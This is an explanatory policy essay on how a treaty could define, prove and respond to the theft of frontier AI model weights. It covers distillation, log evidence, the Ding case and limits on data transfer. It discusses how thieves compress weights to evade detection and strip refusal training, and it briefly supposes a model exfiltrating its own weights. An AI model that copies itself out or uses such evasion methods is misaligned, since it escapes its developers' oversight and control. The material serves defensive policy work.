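# Confirmed theft of frontier model weights as an international emergency trigger

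## What model weights are and what an emergency trigger does

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer starts with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and gradually changes them, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the network gives good answers. The resulting weights are stored as a file. A thief with a full copy of that file and enough computers can run the model just as well as the company that developed it.

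The American research institute RAND (2024) treats the protection of model weights as a matter of national security as well as commerce, at least for frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable that exist at the time. Governments could go further and agree in advance that the confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights triggers an emergency response. A trigger is an agreed condition that obliges the parties to take a stated action once they judge it met. Much of the difficulty is in confirming the theft, because the thief copies the weights, leaving the originals in place, and has good reason to hide.

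### The size of the file, and what else a thief needs

The size of the file is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) multiplied by the precision, which is the number of bytes used to store each one. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 4 trillion bytes, or 4 terabytes. At 1 byte each it takes up 2 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality, so a thief who can compress the weights first has less data to transfer. The 2 trillion figure is only an illustration, since leading developers mostly keep their parameter counts secret, but RAND also put frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow.

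Four terabytes fits on a hard drive that a person can carry out in a bag. Sending it over a network takes about nine hours at a steady gigabit per second, and nearly four days at a tenth of that speed. RAND considers the size an advantage for the defender, because a large transfer is easier to notice or cut off than a small one. The model's architecture, which is the design of the network before training sets the weights, is much harder to guard because it is compact enough for an engineer to memorize.

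A thief needs that architecture too, though RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal it. The thief also needs computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. Current AI chips hold very roughly 200 gigabytes each, so loading a 4-terabyte model takes about twenty of them. That is a real expense, but small compared with the cost of training. RAND's figures are from 2024 and concern older models, but they show the proportions. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes (a thousand make about 750 words). At that rate, the cost of training would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

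A thief who can run a stolen model is still some way from matching its developer. The number of copies the thief can run depends on how many chips it has, from one copy on twenty chips to thousands on a hundred thousand. The model also does not improve unless the thief can train it further, and it loses value as newer models overtake it. The same theft could therefore be grave if the thief is a state with large data centres but modest if it is a gang with a rented server, which makes it hard to draft a clause meant to take effect before the thief is identified.

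### Why a theft could concern every state

A company can make stolen passwords useless by changing them, but it cannot do the same to stolen weights. Even if the thief returns or deletes one copy, nobody can be sure that it was the only one. A response can therefore only limit what the thief does next.

The stolen copy is also likely to be more dangerous than the public product. Some of a developer's safeguards are filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Filters run on the developer's own servers and stay behind when the weights are stolen. The security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document by Anthropic, a leading American developer, that the generally available Claude Fable 5 has exactly the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations may use. The difference is Fable's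 broader filtering, so someone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos.

Other safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many safeguards are of this kind. A thief who copies the weights copies these safeguards too, but can remove them with further training. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) described cheap ways to do this that leave the model's abilities largely intact, and reported no known safety training that could withstand them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), compares stolen weights to weights that a developer has deliberately published, except that the stolen ones may lack the precautions a developer would take before publishing.

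Besides harming the public at large, including people in countries with no AI industry, a theft could intensify rivalry between states. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary who steals weights could erase what may be years of technological lead and worsen a race between states. The victim may then feel pressed to cut corners on its next model. It may also consider sabotaging the thief's data centres before the copy is running at scale, and a thief who expects that has reason to hurry. Nobody knows how likely any government is to act this way. The reasoning resembles older reasoning about surprise attack, and it requires only that both sides believe a few months' lead is decisive.

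The best-known illustration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China steals the weights of the leading American company's newest model, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese AI effort. The scenario is fiction and not evidence of what states would do. It is useful here mostly because it leaves out the difficulties of a real case. The company notices the theft at once, the culprit is obvious, and the White House can move straight to deciding on a response. A real trigger would have to work when the facts arrive late, in pieces, and from interested parties. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how ready the US federal government is for AI-related threats, also includes a scenario in which a state steals a highly powerful model's weights from an American developer.

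Not every government would see a theft as an emergency. A state that has no frontier model and resents depending on those that do might quietly welcome the technology's spread. An argument for a trigger that many states would sign is therefore stronger if it is based on the loss of safeguards, which puts everyone at risk, rather than on one country losing its lead.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has the same form as the "if-then" safety commitments that one of the forewords to the *International AI Safety Report* commends: if this happens, then we do that. Written out, it needs four parts. Take an invented clause: "If an independent examiner finds, with high confidence, that a full copy of a frontier model's weights has left its custodian's control, the parties will share technical evidence within 24 hours." (The custodian is the organisation that lawfully holds the weights, usually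 the developer or its cloud provider.)

The condition is the event that must occur, here the theft of a full copy of the weights. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June already lists such an event, the "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights," among its critical safety incidents. Exfiltration means copying data out of a protected system without permission. But a definition alone does not establish how certain anyone must be that the event has occurred.

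The standard of proof in the invented clause is "high confidence". Investigators commonly grade their judgements low, moderate or high according to how well the evidence supports them. The right grade to require depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. The dilemma is acute for a trigger, because the thief can make more copies during the days investigators spend raising their confidence from moderate to high.

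Someone also has to decide whether the evidence meets the standard. The custodian has the best access to the facts and the most to lose by admitting them. Its government may have good intelligence that it will not share. An outside examiner is more credible to foreign states, if the custodian grants access. Drafters can easily leave unclear who decides, but a clause with that gap will probably stall on the first contested case.

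The response is whatever the parties have bound themselves to do, which could be as mild as a call over a crisis line or as severe as sanctions. A mild response can rest on weaker evidence. If the parties exchange information about a theft that turns out not to have happened, they lose only a little time, whereas punishing a country for a theft it did not commit is a much more serious error.

Underneath the drafting there are three questions of fact, and it is easy to run them together:

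- Did the weights leave the custodian's control?
- Who took them?
- Is a state responsible?

Each of these questions requires different evidence. The custodian's own records of access and network traffic are the main evidence of whether the weights left. Identifying who took them depends on the intruder's tools, accounts and habits. Establishing whether a state is responsible may depend on secret intelligence, and also on a legal judgement about when a government answers for what a contractor or a patriotic amateur did.

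The answers can also arrive separately and in any order. Suppose cameras record an employee walking out with a drive. The company knows within hours that the weights are gone and who has them, but it may never learn whether a foreign service was paying the employee. Or suppose an intelligence agency finds a foreign laboratory running what looks like an American model, while the American company finds nothing unusual in its logs. In that case there is a suspect state before a loss has been established. A loss-based trigger fires once the loss is established, whoever the thief was, while a culprit-based trigger fires only once a responsible party has been named to an agreed standard. A treaty's choice between them determines how much investigation must be finished before anyone is obliged to act.

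### Where things stand

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but a leak can happen without an intruder. The cases that drew attention in 2026 do not seem to change this. In September, three US agencies warned that Chinese companies were systematically extracting the abilities of American models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The method was distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers and does not copy its weights. In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at outside firms had used a flaw to reach models they were not authorized to use, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, Mythos Preview had been reachable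 this way for about two weeks, but nobody gained access to the weights.

The lack of publicly reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a victim who does notice may not disclose it. It also makes sense to ask how hard a theft would be.

The usual measure of security is the five-level scale from RAND's 2024 study. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who go after easy targets. Level 3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. RAND's categories of attacker lie on a continuum, so the boundaries between levels are not sharp. The step from 3 to 4 still matters most here, because level 4 is the first meant to stop attackers backed by a government.

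On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both sit at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. The objection is fair against the exact score, because an outsider cannot see most of what separates a 3 from a slightly lower or higher score. It is weaker against the broader warning about state hackers, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, as Faisal and ai.rud.is both describe it, puts sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its protections. Anthropic added that no frontier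 developer meets that bar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also places the frontier companies at roughly level 3.

The dispute also illustrates, on a small scale, the problem of who decides whether a theft has occurred. If a company can contest a routine security rating because the assessors had no inside access, it can contest a finding of theft on the same ground, and so can an accused state. Governments that want an outside examiner's finding to be accepted would need to secure that access in advance.

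These levels do not show that only a state could have carried out a theft. A company just below level 3 may not reliably stop a good criminal group, and insiders have other ways to reach the weights. A confirmed theft from a well-defended company should, at most, somewhat raise suspicion of a state.

The gap is unlikely to close quickly. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures can slow the development of new models, and they conflict with the business because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the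 companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic has meanwhile put in place some controls that directly address theft, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. These are among the ten controls that ai.rud.is lists from the August report. The report's public version withholds caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which six. The report also predicts that stealing weights will become comparatively more attractive as developers check their customers more carefully and limit distillation, because legitimate ways of getting at a model's abilities will become harder.

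## Deciding what counts as a theft

The phrase "theft of a frontier model's weights" could cover half a file, last year's model, or a copy that the developer handed over under a court order. Drafters have to settle such cases beforehand, because after a loss each government will prefer the reading that suits it. A narrow definition may exclude a dangerous loss on a technicality, while a broad one may trigger the emergency response so often that the parties stop taking it seriously. The risk of triggering it too often is greatest with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

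### How much of the model, and which model

If the clause required a full copy, investigators could compare the amount of data that left with the size of the file, but the clause would not cover a thief who had nine-tenths of a model and could patch the rest. A language model consists of layers that process text in turn. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some openly published models, with little loss on question-answering tests after light retraining. Harder abilities may suffer more, and a thief cannot always choose which pieces are missing.

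It makes more sense to judge a partial copy by how much the thief would have to spend to replace what is missing. The copy could count if its holder can run the model, or can restore most of its abilities for a small fraction of the original training cost. The custodian can estimate this by deleting the same parts from its own copy and testing what remains, ideally with an outside examiner watching. The clause should also count the total taken over time, because someone who takes 1 percent of the file each week has all of it in under two years, and each transfer may be too small to cause alarm.

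The same test covers compressed copies, which a rule based on file size would miss even when they are usable. Older versions need more care. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of what Mensch called an old model. Such a loss is sometimes minor. But developers also save snapshots during training, and losing one from just before the safety training could be worse than losing the finished product, because the thief would have no refusals to remove. The definition should therefore cover any version and use a capability threshold to exclude the weak ones.

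There are several ways to set that threshold:

- **Training computation.** California's law on frontier models uses 10^26 operations. The number is fairly easy to check, but it ages badly as developers get more ability out of each operation, and it can miss a small model that is unusually good at something dangerous.
- **Test results.** These are closer to what matters. They are also slow to produce and easy to dispute, particularly in the week after a theft.
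- **Comparison with published models.** A thief gains little from a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. A stolen model would count only while it is clearly more capable than every openly published model in at least one dangerous field, such as cyberattack or biology.

The comparison seems the best of these because it stays current as the field advances. Examiners could apply it in advance and keep a confidential register of the models that qualify, including unreleased ones, so that nobody has to argue about capability during an emergency. Developers may resist telling an outside body about unannounced models, and the register would be an attractive target for spies.

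If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the simplest rule is to count taking them as a theft until they are public, and to end the response on the day they are. A thief who takes the weights a month before the planned release gains only a month if the release goes ahead, but the developer may cancel it after final tests. A company embarrassed by a theft could also claim that it had meant to publish all along.

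### Who took the weights, and whether anyone had agreed

The definition of theft should depend on whether the employer agreed to the copying. A definition based on "unauthorized access" would miss many insiders, whose jobs give them access. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described the case of Linwei Ding, convicted in January of taking large volumes of confidential information while working at Google. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

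Much of what Ding took concerned Google's AI chips, so a trigger limited to weights would not cover it. Nor would it cover the spring 2026 breach of Mercor, a supplier of training data. Hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, the same size as the illustrative model in the previous section, so the volume of a transfer is weak evidence of what it contained.

Theft is harder to define when a government takes the weights. If the definition covers only unlawful copying, a state that hosts a foreign company's data centre could pass a decree, seize the servers and say that no theft had occurred. If it covers any copying without the custodian's consent, an American court order against an American developer might set off an international emergency. A workable compromise exempts only the custodian's own government, acting under its own law. That exemption may alarm rival states, since a government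 that commandeers its best model could be preparing to use it against them. But states with frontier developers are unlikely to sign anything stricter, and drafters who want to cover such a takeover would do better to write a separate clause.

A model might also copy its own weights to an outside server if it works as an agent with permission to run commands on its developer's machines. Researchers call this self-exfiltration. The copy would still need chips to run on, but the custodian would have lost control of it, just as if a spy had stolen it. Any definition that begins "when a person or state takes" would exclude this case. Early evidence may not distinguish it from an ordinary intrusion, because a hacker who has hijacked the model's account leaves much the same traces. It is safer to define the event by where the weights are and to investigate afterwards how they got there.

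The leak of LLaMA in 2023 shows that people can confirm that model weights have leaked without knowing whether anyone stole them. In February of that year, Meta offered this family of models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a link through which people download a file from one another. Anyone could then download the weights, and an approved researcher could check that they were real by comparing them with Meta's copy. Nobody has publicly established whether an approved researcher posted the weights, which would have broken the licence but not been theft, or an outsider stole them from a researcher's computer.

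A government can decide whether to warn its hospitals and banks without knowing whether leaked weights were stolen, but it needs to know that before deciding whom to punish. A theft can also leave no public sign that the weights have got out, as when a spy service quietly copies them. So a definition should have one term for the loss of the weights and a narrower one for theft.

### Weights recovered through the front door

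Most of these cases involve someone copying a file. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that some weights can be extracted using only the interface available to paying customers. For less than $20 in queries, the attack recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models in a mathematically equivalent form. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

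The result is now dated, and one layer of a small model is far less than a frontier model. It still matters for drafting because the researchers obtained real weights without breaking into anything. A clause about weights should cover them however someone obtains them, and rely on the usefulness test to exclude a single layer.

### Is distillation theft?

Distillation also uses ordinary access to a model, but it produces a different model with its own weights. Much of it is routine. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, Toner noted, and some developers, including OpenAI, sell tools that help customers distill models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is about companies that secretly distill a competitor's model.

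Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, described the first detailed public case. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic said it had tied each campaign to a laboratory with high confidence, using internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

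The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns. Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum named no companies. In a concession that matters for defining theft, Kratsios wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original," as quoted by Asia Times. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander," according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

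A day earlier, a committee of the House of Representatives had advanced a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, to identify and sanction the companies responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill targets "model extraction." A treaty that borrowed the phrase "model theft" from American usage could therefore cover distillation without anyone deciding that it should.

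The US government's most specific accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory on distillation by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness," and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. The six had allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxy services, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies describe the extraction of answers rather than weights, and they allege only that the Chinese government was likely aware of it, which is a weaker charge than direction or support.

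For the companies they cover in most detail, the agencies list the American models used, the abilities sought and the Chinese models that benefited. They also describe patterns of behaviour, such as groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). These details make the accusation easier to test than the one in the April memorandum, but outsiders still have to take the underlying records largely on trust. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed the activity, and read the phrase about government awareness as an inference.

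The agencies' dates for DeepSeek's distillation are hard to reconcile with their list of source models. They say the distillation for R1 and V3 took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have had later updates to the models in mind, or they may have merged two periods. The discrepancy does not undermine the general accusation, but an accused state would use it in its defense, and an examiner would need to resolve it before anyone acted.

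Other evidence supports the advisory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China since February. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, however, and Just Security had already observed that the debate rested on disclosures by the targeted laboratories. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) is more independent. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. The claim that Chinese developers distil American models at scale now looks well supported, but whether to call this theft is a separate question.

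Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that distillation is theft because the laboratories use fraud to acquire abilities their rivals spent heavily to develop, replacing banned accounts within hours. The article concedes that whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is unsettled, and suggests that American law on unauthorized computer access may fit better. Toner offered a narrower legal argument, that distillation might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Some of the methods plainly involve theft. Anthropic describes proxy services that open accounts with stolen credit cards and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

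The best reason for including distillation in a trigger, though, is that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the same concern. If an emergency response exists because dangerous abilities may spread without safeguards, it seems odd to leave out distillation, which is one of the ways they spread.

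By contrast, Toner told the Senate that distillation "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale". It can speed up or replace some stages of a competitor's work, but the competitor still has to build and train a model. Toner also pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged the conduct a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Companies ordinarily respond to such breaches by closing accounts and suing.

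American developers also face a charge of hypocrisy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing them over training data. Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns involved fraudulent accounts, and that the American government's security interest does not depend on its companies' innocence. That answer is reasonable in Washington, but it will persuade fewer people in a treaty negotiation, where the other governments have their own security interests and some have publishers who are suing the developers.

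For a trigger concerned with weights, the case for excluding distillation is stronger. The custodian can still ban the accounts, change the model's answers or withdraw the model, none of which works on a stolen file. Distillation also happens all the time, so a trigger that counted it would have fired in February 2026 and probably never switched off. There is no natural volume threshold either. On Anthropic's figures, a threshold of a million exchanges would have caught MiniMax and Moonshot but missed DeepSeek, the company the three agencies describe at greatest length.

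This leaves a gap, which would widen if distilled models came close to matching their originals. The parties could cover it with a separate, milder duty, perhaps to share technical evidence about large distillation campaigns. Because stolen and distilled models may give similar answers, the parties would also need fingerprints to tell them apart. Fingerprints are features of a model that show what it was derived from.

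### A sample definition

The following wording puts these choices together. The 5 percent figure is a placeholder for negotiators to argue over.

> A *loss of control* occurs when a copy of a registered model's weights is on a system without the custodian's agreement and the custodian cannot reliably remove it. The copy may be of any version, whole or partial, compressed or not, and may have left in one transfer or many. It counts if its holder could run the model, or could restore most of the model's abilities for less than 5 percent of the original training cost. Weights that the custodian deliberately published do not count, nor does a copy that the custodian's own government obtains under its own law. A separate model trained on the registered model's answers is not a copy. A loss of control is a *theft* if a person, organisation or state deliberately took the copy without the consent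 of whoever lawfully held it.

A loss-based trigger needs only the first paragraph. Applied to the cases above, and assuming in each that the model is on the register, the definition gives these results:

| Case | Loss of control? | Theft? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee carries out a compressed copy | Yes | Yes |
| A hacker copies nine-tenths of the file | Yes, if the rest is cheap to restore | Yes, on the same condition |
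| A foreign state seizes a data centre and keeps the weights | Yes | Yes |
| The custodian's own government compels it to hand over a copy | No | No |
| An approved researcher posts the weights online | Yes | No |
| The developer publishes the wrong file by mistake | Yes, once somebody downloads it | No |
| A model copies itself out, with nobody directing it | Yes | No |
| A spy takes weights due for publication next month | Yes, until publication | Yes, until publication |
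| Researchers work out one layer through the public interface | No | No |
| A competitor distils the model through fraudulent accounts | No | No |

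## Proving that the weights left the developer's control

To establish a loss of control, an examiner needs evidence that a usable copy of the weights is somewhere the custodian cannot reach. Most evidence comes from the custodian's own machines and supports a weaker claim. A log may show that somebody had access to read the weights, but not whether they copied them. Even if copying is proved, the copy may never have left the custodian's systems, or only a useless fraction of the file may have left. A company that has proved only access will be tempted either to say nothing or to announce a catastrophic theft.

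### The custodian's records, from weakest to strongest

The storage system that holds the weights usually logs which account opened which file, and when. An entry under an account whose user had no reason to open the file is evidence of access. If the system also records how many bytes it sent, the log may help show that someone copied the file to another machine, though that machine could be in the same room. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to change or delete entries, and companies discard old logs to save space. Much innocent activity leaves similar entries, because backup programs and engineers moving a model to new servers also read the whole file.

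Developers can also encrypt the stored weights and keep the decryption key in a separate system, which releases it only to approved machines. Records of key releases are better evidence than access logs, partly because there are far fewer of them and someone who controls the storage does not automatically control the keys. A release to an unknown machine proves that the machine could have read the weights if it also had the file. But servers request the key whenever they restart, and a server already running the model holds the weights unencrypted, so a theft from it may leave no key record.

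Records of outbound traffic are the first evidence of whether anything left. Network equipment records how much data each machine sent to each address, and 4 terabytes sent from a weight server to an address that nobody recognizes is hard to explain away. But the contents are normally encrypted, so the records show only the volume and destination. They also don't cover weights carried out on a drive. Backups to an outside storage firm and transfers between data centres look much like theft, and a developer whose model runs in several companies' clouds routinely sends complete copies of the weights to outside addresses. The examiner therefore needs a list of legitimate transfers, confirmed by someone who is not a suspect.

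A disk or memory image is an exact copy of everything a machine held at one moment. Investigators may find the intruder's tools in it, or pieces of the weight file in a folder where no legitimate program would put them. This is about the best proof of copying they can find inside a company, although stray copies can be innocent, because engineers make temporary ones when they test or repair something. The contents of memory are lost when someone switches the machine off, often a well-meaning administrator who has just discovered the break-in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a yearly report by Google's security firm Mandiant, adds that investigators often find few traces on routers and similar devices, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools.

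Decoy files are named to look like valuable weights, but their contents are worthless. They have no legitimate users, so any attempt to open one raises an alarm. Virus scanners and the company's own security testers cause some false alarms, but other normal work rarely does. An opened decoy is good evidence that somebody was searching for weights, and a decoy found outside the company proves that some data got out, but neither proves that the real weights did.

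A copy found outside the developer's control proves that the weights got out, provided examiners can show that it descends from the allegedly stolen file and not from a licensed, published or distilled version. The copy may not show when or how the weights left, and a careful thief may never let anyone see one.

Without such a copy, the case depends on having several records that agree, and on how independent they are. Two logs that the same administrator can edit are little better as evidence than one. An unusual file access, a key release and a burst of traffic within the same hour are much more convincing if three separately controlled systems recorded them.

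### What the logs proved about Linwei Ding

No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so the nearest courtroom test of this kind of evidence is the case of Linwei Ding, who took trade secrets about Google's AI chips and software but no weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

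Google's systems recorded these uploads, but nobody noticed them at the time. The security team first questioned Ding on 8 December 2023, after spotting 66 newer uploads. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reported that the investigator closed the case after Ding denied looking for another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Three weeks later, somebody outside the company told Google that Ding had been pitching a start-up to investors in Beijing. Investigators searched the older logs only after this tip, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

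The FBI searched Ding's personal accounts in January 2024 and found the files there, so prosecutors had both a record of the transfer and the copied files. Ding's work laptop had also logged him deleting thousands of exported files after Google cut off his network access. Google's door system wrongly recorded Ding in the California office on days he spent in China, and camera footage showed that another employee had scanned his badge.

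In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The defense had argued that Ding never used or passed on the documents, and that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced in September to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, but so far the theft has been proved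 to a criminal standard without proof of a link to a state.

Prosecutors also took a long time to settle how much Ding had taken. In the March 2024 indictment they put it at more than 500 files, and in February 2025 the US Department of Justice raised the figure to more than 1,000. At trial the government argued that 105 of the documents were trade secrets. A trigger that required an exact inventory of the loss would have been delayed by at least a year, even though investigators had access to the suspect's account.

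Google's tracking software records six million uploads and downloads a day, according to The Wire China, so a few thousand pages are easy to overlook. A detection rule that wrongly flagged one event in 100,000 would produce 60 false alarms a day. Four terabytes of weights should be much easier to notice. For an emergency trigger, the more worrying fact is that Google held proof of the first uploads for 19 months before anyone looked at it.

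### When the logs are already gone

Google still had the old logs, but another developer might not. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on intrusions the firm investigated in 2025, gives a median dwell time (the period between an intruder's entry and its discovery) of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The espionage figure is the better guide to a theft of weights, because ransomware gangs often announce themselves to demand payment, which pulls the overall median down. Both figures leave out undiscovered intrusions.

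Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives its users hidden access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so investigators often cannot tell how the intruder got in or how much data left. Mandiant has also seen intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files. It warns that a victim who cannot establish the extent of a breach may have to assume the worst and disclose it. In 34 percent of the 2025 cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from an outsider, as Google did about Ding's start-up, and in another 14 percent, from the attackers.

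A treaty could reasonably require custodians of registered models to keep access, key and traffic records for at least two years. Two years of records would have covered Ding's uploads and the average BRICKSTORM case, and storing them would cost very little compared with training the model.

### How long a transfer takes

A custodian can also slow a theft down by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Let S be the size of the file, C the daily cap and k the factor by which a thief can compress the file. The shortest possible transfer time in days is then

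T = S / (k × C)

Transferring a 4-terabyte file (4,000 gigabytes) under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day takes 40 days, or 40/k days if the file is compressed by a factor of k. If intruders typically go unnoticed for D days, a custodian needs a cap below S / (k × D), where S is the file size, for the transfer to take longer than that. The last column below uses the espionage median of 122 days for D.

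| Compression | Data to send | Time at 100 GB a day | Cap that stretches the transfer to 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 GB | 40 days | 33 GB a day |
| 4-fold | 1,000 GB | 10 days | 8 GB a day |
| 16-fold | 250 GB | 2.5 days | 2 GB a day |
| 32-fold | 125 GB | 1.25 days | 1 GB a day |

Even these caps would be too loose for half of the espionage cases, which lasted longer than the median.

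Ordinary compression has to leave the model ready to run, which limits it to about fourfold. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement, compressing models much harder and repairing the damage afterwards with further training. A thief can afford this because it costs far less than training from scratch. The researchers reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the original training data, it scored 54.9 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, though the two bit counts imply about 14-fold.

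The evidence for larger models is mixed. A version with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 percent to 61.2 percent at about sevenfold compression and to 48.5 percent at about tenfold, although the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They expect bigger models to compress better and point to one with 70 billion parameters whose weights changed little at 160-fold compression, but they did not test whether it still worked. I would not treat these results as a measure of how far a frontier model can be compressed and still work. A custodian setting a cap should still plan for 16-fold compression, since underestimating compression is the worse mistake.

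Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression affects the chance of detecting a theft. Their calculation assumes that a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, about 3.6 terabytes, can be stolen only through the service's ordinary answers to users, and that the custodian has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing on any given day. At the upper end of their assumptions, for a service that produces text and images, 32-fold compression cuts the time needed from about 118 days to under 4, and the chance of detection before the theft is complete from 11 percent to 0.4 percent. For a text-only service, the time falls from 6,000 days to 188, and the chance of detection from near certainty to 17 percent. These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed 0.1 percent, and the calculation does not account for a more active thief being easier to spot. Compression of nearly 32-fold also lowered the small Qwen model's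 exam score by eight points.

The cap must also allow normal service. The same paper estimates 30 kilobytes of text per user per day, so 100 gigabytes is enough for about 3.3 million users. A service with 100 million users sends out about 3 terabytes daily, so its total traffic reveals little, and the custodian would have to set caps for each group of machines. Two papers, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), propose checking the model's answers to limit how much hidden data they could carry while keeping false alarms rare.

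Two of the three defences that Brown and colleagues tried did little. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which at best turns 2.5 days into 2.75. Rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces taken at different times do not fit together, proved easy to reverse for a single layer, though much harder for a whole model.

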